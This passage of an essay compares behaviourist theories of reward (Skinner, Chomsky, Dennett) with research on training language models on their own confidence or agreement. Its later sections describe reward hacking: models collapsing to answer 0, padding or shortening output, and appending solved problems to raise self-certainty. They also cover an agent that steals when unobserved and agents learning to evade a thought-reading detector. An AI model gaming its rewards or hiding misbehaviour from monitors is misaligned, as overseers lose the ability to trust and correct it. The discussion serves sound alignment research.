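Dennett gives the example of a person who hands his wallet to a robber. If conditioning were the whole explanation, he might also hand it over after the robber had shown him that the gun was empty, or while the robber stood between two policemen. Most people presumably wouldn't, even if they had never been robbed. Skinner could answer that they have learned rules about guns from other people. That is probably right, but a single fact about the gun can still change what someone does before the new behaviour has been rewarded, which is hard to explain without the stored information that Skinner wanted to avoid.

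### Chomsky's charge

The most damaging criticism of *Verbal Behavior* is the linguist Noam Chomsky's *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). Chomsky thought it was perfectly appropriate for Skinner's laboratory work to define reinforcers by their effect on behaviour.

But on this definition, the law of effect means only that whatever strengthens behaviour strengthens behaviour, which is a tautology. The claim that nobody learns to speak without reinforcement could be more substantial, but only if Skinner could identify reinforcers before seeing their effects.

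Chomsky thought that Skinner instead counted almost anything as a reinforcer. In Skinner's examples, an artist's effects on other people reinforce him even when he isn't there to see them, and readers in later centuries reinforce a writer. A scientist finds it reinforcing to publish a result that upsets a rival's theory, and people find it reinforcing to "hear" their own names when nobody has mentioned them. Chomsky wrote that a reinforcer therefore need not reach the person or even exist, since "it is sufficient that it be imagined or hoped for". Saying that something reinforces a person then means little more than that he wants it, likes it or wishes it were true.

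The woman's imagined apology is an example. If the only evidence that it reinforced her ringing is that she rang, calling it a reinforcer adds nothing to saying that she wanted an apology.

Still, Chomsky was too quick to dismiss imagined reinforcers. An imagined apology may never happen, but imagining it is an event in a brain and could have effects there. Skinner's real difficulty was that he could tell whether someone had imagined it, and how rewarding that was, only from the behaviour he wanted to explain.

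Behaviourists have not conceded the argument. Palmer (2006), in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, mentions MacCorquodale's 1970 rebuttal and argues that Chomsky's later remarks reveal serious misunderstandings of the place of Skinner's work in science. Skinner also said that he did not offer his everyday examples as proof, because he thought the proof lay in the basic analysis of behaviour. A geologist reasons in much the same way when she explains a valley by a glacier nobody saw, but she can look for traces such as scratched rocks, and Skinner had no comparable traces of imagined rewards.

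Songbirds provide better evidence than Skinner or Chomsky had in 1959. Skinner supposed that when a child alone in the nursery babbles something that resembles other people's speech, the resemblance automatically reinforces the babbling. Chomsky criticised this example, and cited reports that some birds learn features of their song before they can sing it as evidence of learning without reward. The finch seems to memorise his tutor's song without any obvious reward, as Chomsky would expect. When he practises, a good match seems to strengthen what he has just sung, much as Skinner supposed for the child.

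### Do prediction errors give the word its content back?

The learning rule can answer Chomsky's objection if researchers measure the reward before they look at the choice it is supposed to explain. In Dabas and colleagues' experiment with imagined acquaintances, for example, participants rated how pleasant each event was before they chose again.

Suppose a participant values Sally at 0.8 and Harry at 0.3, chooses Sally three times, and finds all three imagined events unpleasant. Under the rule, with a learning rate of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 5, Sally's value falls to 0.64, 0.51 and then 0.41, and the chance of choosing her again falls from 92% to 63%. If habit drove the choices, choosing Sally three times would instead make the participant more likely to choose her again. The rule's predictions can therefore be wrong for a given person, and a habit model fit some participants better.

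Under the rule, imagining an apology the woman fully expects should teach her nothing, however much she wants it, so the rule is also more than a paraphrase of "wanting".

Researchers usually weaken such tests by fitting the learning rate and the sensitivity to the same choices that the model is meant to explain. A more demanding test would be to estimate these numbers from the first half of a person's choices and use them to predict the second half.

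A more serious problem is that a modeller can choose almost any reward function. Suppose the woman dials, hangs up, eats some cake and dials again. A modeller could give her a reward of 1 for each of these actions in that order and 0 for anything else. The model would fit her behaviour perfectly without explaining why she behaved that way.

Chomsky made a similar complaint about curiosity. In one experiment he cites, monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was to look out of a window for 30 seconds. Reinforcement theorists could fit such results into their theory only by adding a drive to explore, and that drive explains nothing if the learning is the only evidence for it. But theorists who add this drive can use it to predict how long a monkey will work for a new view compared with a familiar one, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

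The finch experiments avoid the problem better than most because the researchers chose which versions of a syllable to distort, so they knew in advance which ones the bird should come to sing less often. "Reinforcement" can therefore have a clear meaning even when the standard is inside the animal. But researchers have to describe what the animal expects and what it compares its song with, and many behaviourists hoped to do without both.

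### Are the causes outside the organism?

An agent that plans when it has to choose and one that has learned from simulated rewards can have exactly the same history, yet behave differently when they find out that the food in the next room is gone. Nobody could predict this difference from the agents' rewards and surroundings alone. Chomsky made the general point that to predict the behaviour of a complex organism or machine, we should expect to need to know how it processes information as well as what happens around it.

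A defender could point out that the difference between the agents must have come from somewhere, such as a designer or natural selection. But if "outside" includes everything that shaped an animal's ancestors, no experiment could count against the claim.

If "outside" means the rewards and stimuli in an animal's own life, the claim is testable and probably false. Nobody rewards a young finch for singing well. The rats suddenly approached the salt lever because the state of their bodies had changed. Such states can have outside causes, here the injections, but the injections explain the rats' behaviour only together with what the rats had learned and how their brains used it.

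Skinner also looked outside the person for causes because he thought an explanation of behaviour must not presuppose what it is meant to explain. If someone reaches for a wallet because he thinks of it as a wallet, Skinner would say that the thought needs explaining as much as the reaching does. This is a useful warning against lazy explanations, but it doesn't rule out all inner causes. Dreamer 4's world model, for example, is inside the program, and its designers can describe how the program learned it and how it affects what the program does.

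### Do thoughts obey the same laws?

*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes Skinner as writing, "The skin is not that important as a boundary". If he was right, rewarding a thought should make it more frequent, just as rewarding a lever press with food does.

There is some evidence that it does. The matching law, which Richard Herrnstein discovered in pigeons, says that animals divide their behaviour between two options in proportion to the rewards they get from each:

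share of responses to A = rewards from A ÷ (rewards from A + rewards from B)

Under the matching law, an animal that gets 30 rewards an hour from A and 10 from B should make 75% of its responses to A. Ainslie cites an experiment by Heyman and Moncaleano in which the only reward for paying attention was a chance to add up small numbers. People's attention followed the matching law, although they made no physical response and nobody told them whether their sums were right.

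Treating thoughts as separate behaviour also helps to explain why people make plans they don't carry out. The woman may enjoy planning the call, because in her plan her brother is reasonable, but find ringing him unpleasant. If planning and ringing each have their own consequences, she could keep planning for months. Her pleasant plans would lead to action only if she had learned to connect planning with ringing, for instance because she felt foolish whenever she planned to ring and didn't.

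The evidence that imagined events reinforce other behaviour is weaker than the evidence that rewards can strengthen thoughts. Dougher and colleagues' experiments on covert reinforcement did not support Cautela's theory, and Dabas and colleagues did not show that the images themselves caused the effect.

Reasoning is even harder to explain by conditioning. Skinner thought that hearing "The telephone is out of order" makes people respond to the telephone as they already respond to things that are out of order. Chomsky asked what those responses could be. Depending on what they want, people might fly into a rage, repair the telephone or throw it away. The woman, who has been dreading her call, might be relieved. Reward may have taught her to pay attention to what people tell her, but that does not explain why this news implies that she can't ring.

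Private events are also difficult to check. *On the "Strength" of Behavior* argues that if a cause is unobservable by definition, explanations that rely on it become circular. It discusses an imaginary machine that prints people's thoughts from their physiological activity. If someone denied having a thought the machine printed, how could anyone know whether she was lying? One way to compare the printout with her own account would be to see which better predicts what she does next. Brain scanners are a very crude version of this machine, since they can sometimes detect that a person is probably thinking of a face.

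Ainslie thinks behaviourists can now accept that reward governs purely mental processes, unless they still feel bound by Skinner's old rule against dealing with them. He thinks this may have removed the last theoretical barrier between behavioural and cognitive accounts of choice. Dennett finds Skinner inconsistent about mental terms, willing to talk about imagining in one place and objecting to such words in another, often on the same page. This may explain how Skinner could hold such a rule while treating thoughts as behaviour.

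According to *Do We Need the Environment to Explain Operant Behavior?*, the two schools don't often study the same problems, but when they do, they use increasingly similar methods.

### Dennett's argument

Dennett starts from the premise that psychology is supposed to explain how there can be intelligent creatures. Economists can explain the law of supply and demand by assuming that people know what they want and are not fools, but psychologists have to explain that intelligence. If a psychologist says that a clever little man in the head makes the decisions, someone still has to explain how the little man can be clever.

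Darwin solved a similar problem by using natural selection to explain why wings are good for flying without assuming that anyone designed them. The law of effect could do the same for behaviour within a single lifetime, because rewards can select useful responses without anyone needing to understand them.

Dennett then imagines how minds might have evolved. Some creatures have only fixed reactions, such as how a spider builds its web. Others can change what they do, and natural selection favours those in which events like eating strengthen useful behaviour. Dennett calls these Skinnerian creatures. They have to try an action before they can learn whether it is good, which is slow and can be fatal.

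Suppose some of these creatures are born with a part of the brain that responds to a possible action before they take it, and makes that action more or less likely. Dennett calls this part an inner environment. It would favour harmful actions in some creatures and make no difference in others. In a lucky few it would mostly favour useful actions, and those creatures would be more likely to survive. The philosopher Karl Popper said this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", meaning that a creature can reject a harmful action without first trying it.

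The inner environment doesn't have to be intelligent, because it only has to respond to physical features that usually go with useful actions. It could also improve with experience, so that a creature learns how to learn.

This shows only that selection can happen inside the head. Dennett argues for the stronger claim that learning requires selection. He says that when a system learns, it acquires a new design, and the information in that design must come from somewhere.

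| Where the new design comes from | What Dennett concludes |
|---|---|
| Entirely from outside, as when a programmer rewrites a program | Someone else redesigned the system, so it did not learn |
| From inside, where the old design already guaranteed it | An earlier process designed the change, so the system did not really learn |
| From inside, but the old design did not settle the result | Something arbitrary made a difference, and the old design had to select |
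| Partly from inside and partly from outside | The same, except that the arbitrary part can come from the world |

According to Dennett, all genuine learning falls into the last two rows. An arbitrary change is unlikely to be an improvement unless the system can reject bad changes. So at some level the system must generate candidates and test them, a process artificial intelligence researchers call generate-and-test.

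Dennett admits this argument is sketchy. His wider case also relies on two assumptions he considers reasonable but can't prove. One is that a complete psychology is possible. The other, known as Church's thesis, is that a simple idealised computer could carry out any procedure that doesn't require intelligence to follow.

The argument works better as a condition on explanations than as a description of how people learn. Suppose a message tells the woman that her brother has a new phone number, and she dials it correctly the first time, without trying out other numbers even in her head. Dennett could still call this selection, because the message reached her by chance and she accepted it based on what she already knew, whereas she might have rejected one from a stranger. But if believing a message counts as selection, it is hard to think of any learning that would not count.

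A golfer who misses to the right doesn't have to generate strokes at random, because she can see from the miss that she should aim further left. Dennett's argument can't establish anything nearly as specific as Thorndike's law of effect.

*What Darwin Got Wrong* uses the comparison between Skinner and Darwin to attack natural selection. If the two theories propose essentially the same mechanism, and hardly anyone still believes Skinner's, why does everyone believe Darwin's? The most likely answer is that the same mechanism can explain a great deal about species and much less about speech. But the challenge also shows why a resemblance to natural selection is not evidence for the law of effect, so Dennett needs his argument about information to support that law.

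### The machinery around the reward

Even if learning always involves some selection, selection may be only a small part of it. Critics of reinforcement learning as a theory of the mind point out that a reward is just a number, and that before it can be useful, the agent has to notice which features of a situation matter and come up with a few plausible actions.

As a rough calculation, suppose the woman knows 1,000 words and wants to open her call with a ten-word sentence. There are 10³⁰ possible strings of ten words, most of them nonsense. Picking one takes about 100 yes-or-no decisions if each decision halves the number of possibilities. If she can immediately think of five sensible openings, choosing between them takes a little over two such decisions. By this measure, whatever came up with the five openings did about 98% of the narrowing.

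On this view, psychologists abandoned behaviourism because they began to study the supporting machinery, and reward came to seem unimportant by comparison. The same critics also distrust evidence from the brain, because they say almost any circuit that has some feedback and can adapt looks like reinforcement learning. Even if cells do learn from reward, it doesn't follow that people reason that way, just as a computer that uses only zeros and ones is not limited to statements about zeros and ones.

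The finch recordings address part of this objection. The learning rule predicts that the circuit should respond more strongly to a clean syllable when distortions are common, and by roughly how much. A circuit with only some feedback wouldn't necessarily do this. The point about levels is harder to answer, because knowing how a signal trains a bird's syllables does little to explain how a person works out what to say to her brother.

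One reply is that reinforcement is necessary but not sufficient for understanding behaviour. Suppose a thief tries to rob a woman on a path near her home, and she becomes afraid to walk there. She knows the path is as safe as any other, so she makes herself use it, and after a while the fear fades. Learning from reward and punishment can explain why the fear began and perhaps why it faded, but her reasoning explains why she went back.

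Reasoning can also lead people to worse choices than reward alone would produce. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the player switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first guess is wrong two times in three. Pigeons that play repeatedly do better than people. This may be because people naturally but mistakenly assume that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If so, their beliefs can limit what they learn from reward, but the experiment doesn't show that reward has no effect on them.

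Dennett would say that the supporting machinery needs an explanation too. He agrees that generate-and-test is inefficient unless most of the candidates generated are good, but argues that the ability to generate good ones must have come from earlier selection, either by learning or by evolution. The woman's ability to form her five opening sentences may have come from such selection, but it doesn't follow that rewards taught her to form them. Chomsky pointed out that children pick up much of their language by casually observing and imitating others, and that immigrants' children often learn a second language very quickly from other children in the street.

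### Which claim survives?

The claim that the causes of behaviour lie outside the organism can be defended only if "outside" is defined so broadly that the claim can't be tested. Skinner's view of private events is more defensible, since reward probably affects what people think about, but it doesn't explain how they reason from one thought to another. Dennett's claim is the most defensible of the three, partly because it rules out so little that it is hard to imagine an experiment on learning that would refute it.

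More specific versions of behaviourism make predictions that could prove false. Ainslie expects the rewards of thinking to behave like other rewards, so finding that people enjoy a daydream as much the hundredth time as the first would count against his view.

If imagined events work as rewards, the learning rule implies that the ratings from the scanner should help predict which acquaintances people choose to contact in the following weeks, even after controlling for how much they liked each person to begin with. Dabas and colleagues could have tested this by following their participants for longer.

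Selection among ideas should also be testable. An experimenter could ask people how they would get money back from a relative, interrupting some as soon as they have an idea and letting others think for longer. Independent judges would then rate the answers. If people generate ideas and select the best, those who had longer should give clearly better answers. If the first ideas are just as good, selection at that moment adds little, and the quality of the answers comes mostly from whatever produced the ideas.

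## What do self-generated rewards do in machine agents?

Researchers can train a language model on rewards it computes from its own answers, without telling it which answers are correct. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A confidence reward depends on how certain the model is of what it wrote, or on how much its answers to the same question agree. Unlike the rewards that Dreamer 4 learned from labelled recordings, a confidence reward needs no labels.

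### Rewarding certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, describe a method of this kind called Intuitor. For each maths problem, the model writes seven answers. The training program then scores each answer by its self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over all possible tokens. At one position in the text, with V possible tokens, the score is:

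self-certainty = −(1 ÷ V) × [log(V × p₁) + log(V × p₂) + … + log(V × p_V)]

Here p₁ is the probability of the first possible token, p₂ that of the second, and so on. The score for a whole answer is the average over its positions.

Suppose there are only four possible tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.25, its self-certainty is 0. If it gives one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, its self-certainty is 0.43, and if it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is 2.08. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty because models tend to be less certain about problems they can't solve.

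The program then compares the seven scores with each other:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The advantage works much like the prediction error in the learning rule, with the group's average in place of the expected reward. Because of the division, a narrow lead can produce as large an advantage as a wide one, so training makes the most certain answer more likely even if the model is unsure about all seven.

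Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with about three billion adjustable numbers, on 7,500 maths problems. For comparison, they ran the same training algorithm with two other rewards, one for matching the known answer and one for matching the most common answer in the group.

| Test | Before training | Checked answers | Agreement | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
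| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |

The paper's abstract slightly overstates the maths results in saying they match those from checked answers. Self-certainty produced about three quarters of the improvement that checked answers did. But with a larger model of seven billion parameters, it did as well as checked answers on MATH500 and better on GSM8K.

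The improvement in programming is more surprising, because the model had practised only maths. It may have improved partly because it learned to present what it already knew. An even smaller model scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, mostly because it wrote repetitive nonsense when given questions in a chat format. After training with its own certainty as the reward, it scored 71.1%. Rewarding certainty can't have taught it that much arithmetic, so it presumably already knew the arithmetic and had trouble producing a readable answer.

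Still, the training depends on the model's certainty carrying some information. When Zhao and colleagues gave the three-billion-parameter model random rewards of 0 or 1 instead, its performance got much worse.

### Rewarding agreement

Suppose a model answers a problem four times, giving 12 three times and the correct answer, 15, once. A reward for agreeing with the majority gives 1 to each 12 and 0 to the 15. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so each 12 has an advantage of about 0.58 and the 15 has one of about −1.73.

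| Answer | Agreement reward | Advantage | Checked reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0 | −1.73 | 1 | +1.73 |

On this problem, training with the agreement reward reinforces the wrong answer and discourages the only correct answer most strongly. Using an external check instead reverses the sign of every advantage. If the model later answers 12 all four times, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the agreement reward cannot correct the mistake.

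*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) nevertheless predicts that agreement will be a useful reward as long as the majority answer is right more often than a single answer. Suppose the model gets one problem right 60% of the time. It gets the problem above right 25% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 75%, so its average accuracy across the two is 42.5%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will get the first problem right every time and the second one wrong every time, which raises its average accuracy to 50%.

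He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call this process sharpening and work out how fast it goes. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, and training on one round of votes runs all the way to its best result, then:

new p = p × k ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)

k is greater than 1, and larger when the training penalises the model less for changing. If k is 2.72, the probability of answering 12 rises from 0.75 to 0.89, then to 0.96 and 0.98. Real training moves the probability only part of this distance in each round, but as long as the majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar proof that a majority reward drives the model towards its most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

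On this theory, the most that an agreement reward can do is make a single answer as good as the model's own majority vote.

### How the training fails

Training can end up well below that limit. In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model was trained on science questions with a majority reward. By step 846, it gave 0 as its final answer to every question. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it worked out the correct answer of 68.4 grams but then answered 0, and it got the full reward because all its answers agreed.

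This is similar to the woman deciding that doing nothing counts as keeping her promise. A person's beliefs constrain her fantasies, but nothing comparable constrains an agreement reward.

He et al. found a less extreme version of the same failure. They trained a small model with an agreement reward on about 17,000 maths problems. At first it matched or outperformed a model trained on checked answers. Later the agreement reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They adjusted four training settings, including how many answers the model writes for each problem, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

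Different rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities made the model's answers too brief, because each extra token makes the product smaller. Rewarding low entropy, meaning probabilities concentrated on a few tokens, made the model repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The agreement and self-certainty rewards got worse more slowly.

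Stability also depended on the number of problems. Training stayed stable for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, but not on 512 or more. He et al. think the model overfits a small set without changing much in general. A simpler reason may also contribute. The model's repeated answers to nearly all of the 32 problems soon agreed, so the advantages for those problems were zero and training had little left to strengthen.

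Programming seems to be harder. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared four certainty rewards with a reward for programs that pass tests. The model trained on self-certainty, Intuitor's reward, peaked at about 15.2% of test problems solved around step 50, then fell to 9.3% by step 200. The model trained with real tests reached 15.4% at step 100. One of the entropy rewards briefly did better, reaching 16.6% at step 30, before it also declined. Two of Intuitor's creators worked on the study, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain the poor results for its reward.

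Jin and colleagues trace the failure to response length. Under the certainty rewards, the average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, whereas the model trained with tests still wrote about 5,300. Short answers leave less room for both doubt and reasoning. However, their appendix reports that in longer runs, three of the four rewards led to responses padded almost to the limit of 8,192 tokens, while self-certainty consistently made responses shorter. In all these failures, the model found some easy way to increase its certainty.

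Sampling fewer answers per problem, or penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, seemed to delay this. With eight answers instead of sixteen, the model trained on self-certainty finished at 14.6%. But that run lasted only 80 steps, so its result isn't fairly comparable with the 9.3% after 200 steps.

The starting model also matters. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that internal rewards help base models early in training but do little for models that have already learned to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues report that Intuitor failed on a Llama base model whose accuracy was close to zero, probably because the model couldn't handle the chat format. When they moved from a model with three billion parameters to one with seven billion, their original recipe failed almost immediately. The larger model solved each problem and then went on to an unrelated one. A simpler prompt,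 smaller updates and more answers per problem fixed this.

The two studies of self-certainty disagree about how well certainty tracks correctness after training. Zhao and colleagues found that after their training, the model's certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than after training on checked answers. Jin and colleagues found that certainty rose for right and wrong programs alike, and the gap between them shrank. The studies used different subjects, models and settings, so it's hard to say why their results differ. If certainty does stop tracking correctness, training on it destroys the information that made it useful as a reward.

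### Repairs

One option is to make an agreement reward harder to earn. *Co-rewarding* (2025) has the model answer both a question and a rephrased version of it, and rewards agreement between the answers. This avoided the sharp decline seen with ordinary voting in the same experiments. The method should catch answers that depend on a particular wording, but a model that answers 0 to everything would still earn the reward.

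Another option is to use a confidence reward briefly and then switch to checked answers. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, one pass through the maths problems with each reward gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with checked answers. The approach did less well in programming, where switching after 50 steps of self-certainty did about as well as using tests from the start, and switching after 105 did worse, at 12.0% against 15.4%. A late switch may fail because the model's answers have become too similar. If they all fail the tests, they all get the same reward, so training can't favour one over another.

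He and colleagues had more success when the model checked its work. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is hard, but checking one takes only arithmetic. When a model judged its own solutions and learned from those judgements, its accuracy kept improving. At one point it seemed to exploit its own leniency as a judge, and its judgements became less accurate, but they then recovered. The accuracy of a version that had already learned to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

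The model generated this reward too, so the source of the reward can't be the whole problem. It matters more whether the judgement uses evidence that the answer doesn't already contain. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), similarly says that feedback is more open to exploitation and correlated errors the less it depends on independent evidence.

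The zebra finch has such evidence because he compares his song with a memory of his tutor's. A reward for certainty compares a model's answer only with the model's own predictions. A young finch rewarded for singing whatever he expected to sing would presumably settle on his own babble.

### Why wrong votes do less harm than they should

The example with 12 and 15 makes agreement look worse than it usually is, because it treats one problem in isolation. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that a single update combines the answers to many problems, which all change the same numbers in the model. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, more than 99% of the change in how the model answered any one problem came from the answers to other problems.

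A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong votes. Suppose 76 wrong votes each push with a strength of 1. Their total is 76 if they all push the same way, but typically only about √76, or 8.7, if their directions are unrelated, because they largely cancel. Correct votes add up more because their directions have more in common, perhaps because working carefully helps with many problems at once.

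Wilson and colleagues tested this by working out which way each reward would change the model for the same set of answers. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority answer was wrong on 76, but the combined update from majority voting still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those.

They also added errors to the checked rewards. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. When they instead reversed 20% by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the update's similarity to the right direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. When they reversed about 30% this way, the update pointed slightly the wrong way.

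This helps to explain why rewarding agreement can work well for a while and then fail badly. Early mistakes mostly differ from problem to problem, so they cancel out, but a model that answers 0 to everything makes the same mistake every time, which doesn't cancel. The same reasoning may also explain why certainty is a riskier reward than agreement, since a preference for confident-sounding text applies to every problem. On the same measure, the update from Intuitor's reward scored 0.90, compared with 0.997 for majority voting.

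The theory does not explain everything. Wilson and colleagues trained one model twice on the same problems in the same order, once with rewards from majority votes and once with rewards from checked answers. The model's most common answer out of 64 was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems before training, 77.2% after 20 steps with majority votes, and 84.5% after 20 steps with checked answers. The results differed this much even though the two rewards pointed in nearly the same direction at each step they examined. Their measurements suggest that small shared errors may build up over time, but the runs were too short to show how far.

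### New abilities or firmer preferences?

He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using an entropy reward, to see whether individual answers changed. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. In the other three, the preferred answer switched between right and wrong, usually to an answer the model had already been producing some of the time.

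In another experiment, training on problems the model got wrong could make it answer two other problems correctly. This shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another. However, a similar reward had already led the model from a wrong answer to a right one on both test problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether sharpening spreads to problems where it isn't already known to help.

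Other results go beyond what sharpening on separate problems would allow. In an appendix, He and colleagues report training a model on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, using agreement as the reward and never showing it the answers. The majority answer from 1,024 attempts was right on 50.8% of the problems before training, while a single attempt was right 68.1% of the time afterwards. Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard problems where the majority had been wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as chance variation would produce.

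He and colleagues conclude that the competition result shows a real gain in ability, but that depends on what counts as an ability. A majority vote discards any correct answer that isn't the most common one. If the model had given the right answer in 100 of its 1,024 attempts and the same wrong answer in 300, the vote would be wrong even though the model could already produce the right answer. Training on other problems could make that answer more common by strengthening habits such as checking a calculation. A stricter test would be whether the trained model can solve problems that the original model never solved in thousands of attempts.

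Until someone does that, most of these gains are better described as a sharper preference for answers the model could already give. Sharpening can still be useful, and it can carry over from one problem to another. Zhao and colleagues note that other researchers have asked whether training on checked answers also mainly sharpens existing preferences, so this weakness may not be specific to confidence rewards.

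Continued training can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In Jin and colleagues' study, one model trained on a certainty reward solved 76.7% of a set of competition problems at least once in 32 attempts. After another 25 steps of training, which made it more decisive, it solved only 60.0%.

As with Dreamer 4, researchers set the standard in all these experiments. They decided that certainty or agreement should count as success. The model makes each judgement, but it can't evaluate whether agreement is a worthwhile goal.

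### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviourist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, as most rewards in machine learning do. This use of the word is narrower than Skinner's, since he counted thoughts as behaviour too. An agreement reward is behaviourist even though the model generates it, because anyone could calculate it from the printed answers. Self-certainty isn't, because it uses probabilities that don't appear in the text. But it measures only how sure the model is, not what the model is thinking about or why.

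Byrnes argues that purely behaviourist rewards teach an agent to misbehave when nobody is watching. Suppose a program keeps the accounts for a shop. Stealing brings a reward of 1, getting caught brings a penalty of 10, and honesty brings 0. An auditor catches every theft on weekdays but never works at weekends. Stealing therefore brings a total reward of −9 on weekdays and 1 at weekends. An agent that can tell the days apart will learn to be honest on weekdays and steal at weekends.

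The auditor can make this harder by turning up unpredictably. If the agent can't tell when it is safe, and thefts go unnoticed on two days out of seven, stealing is worth (5 × −9 + 2 × 1) ÷ 7, or about −6.1, so the agent will learn not to steal. But this works only while the agent can't guess when it is safe, and a more capable agent will be better at guessing.

Even if an auditor catches every theft during training, the reward can't determine whether the agent learns "don't steal" or "don't get caught", because both earn exactly the same reward. Which one it learns depends on other things, such as which is simpler or what the agent had learned before. A language model has already read a great deal about both honesty and thieves, so its earlier learning could favour either one.

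People often behave well even when nobody could catch them. Byrnes attributes this to a reward that thoughts can trigger, which he calls Approval Reward. In his account, it feels good to think that someone you admire would approve of you, and bad to think they would disapprove, even if that person is absent and never finds out. Byrnes thinks pride and much of people's willingness to follow norms depend on this reward.

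The woman might, for instance, keep her temper on the phone and feel proud as she imagines what her friend would say. If her brother overpaid her by mistake, she might feel uncomfortable about keeping the money even if he would never notice. A behaviourist reward would make her uncomfortable only once he noticed.

Approval Reward is a plausible account of pride, but the evidence on private standards is mixed. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, private goals did not help students study, though they should have if imagined approval worked as well as real approval. Imagined approval may be weaker, or the students may not have thought anyone they admired would care how much they studied. A behaviourist could also attribute the woman's discomfort to past scoldings. In that case, it should fade over the years if nobody catches her again, whereas Byrnes would expect it to last as long as she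 cares what her friend would think.

### Gaming a reward that reads thoughts

The obvious way to use this idea in a machine is to build a detector that reads the agent's internal activity and penalises the agent for planning to steal. But the agent could learn to evade the detector, just as it learned to avoid the auditor.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 plans, of which 100 involve stealing, and the detector recognises 95 of those. If training eliminates those 95, only 5 of the remaining 905 plans are dishonest. The detector can't recognise any of the five, so its results would now suggest that the agent is completely honest. If those five plans also earn more reward than honest ones, further training will make them more common. This can happen without the agent intending any deception, because training selects plans that the detector misses.

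Intuitor provides some evidence that a model can learn to game a detector that reads its internal state, since self-certainty is a crude detector of this kind. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues scored the answers with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the model in training had learned to add a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the scoring model changed along with the model in training. A detector that keeps learning may therefore be harder to game than a fixed one, but Jin and colleagues' models learned easy ways to become certain even though their rewards changed with them.

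People seem to game their own thought-based rewards too. Someone who wants to keep her brother's money can tell herself that he owes her for all those birthday presents. Once she no longer thinks of keeping it as theft, she doesn't have the thought that would have hurt. If Approval Reward works as Byrnes describes, we should expect people to learn this kind of excuse.

A defender of thought-based rewards could reply that disguising a plan makes it less effective. An agent that wants to steal money without getting caught has to keep track of whose money it is and who might notice. If the detector responds to those ideas, the agent can't avoid them without planning less well. This may be why excuses work better for small temptations than for bank robberies. But the reply assumes that the agent has only one way of representing the facts, and a large neural network might have many.

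Byrnes presents thought-based rewards as something to investigate and does not claim to have a design that would make a powerful agent safe. He is also unsure whether it would be wise to give a machine something like Approval Reward. There is good reason to hesitate, because whether a wish for approval leads to good behaviour depends on whose approval the agent wants. Members of a gang, for example, may be proud of robbing people. An agent could also try to win approval by flattering people or by changing what they approve of.

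An experiment could compare the two kinds of reward. Researchers would penalise some agents for visible misbehaviour and others whenever a detector found thoughts about misbehaving. They would then give both groups chances to misbehave that seem unobserved, and check the agents' thoughts with a second detector not used in training. If the agents trained on their thoughts misbehaved less than the others, and the second detector's results matched the first's, that would support Byrnes. If they misbehaved just as often while the first detector found nothing, the training would only have taught them to think about misbehaviour in ways that detector misses.
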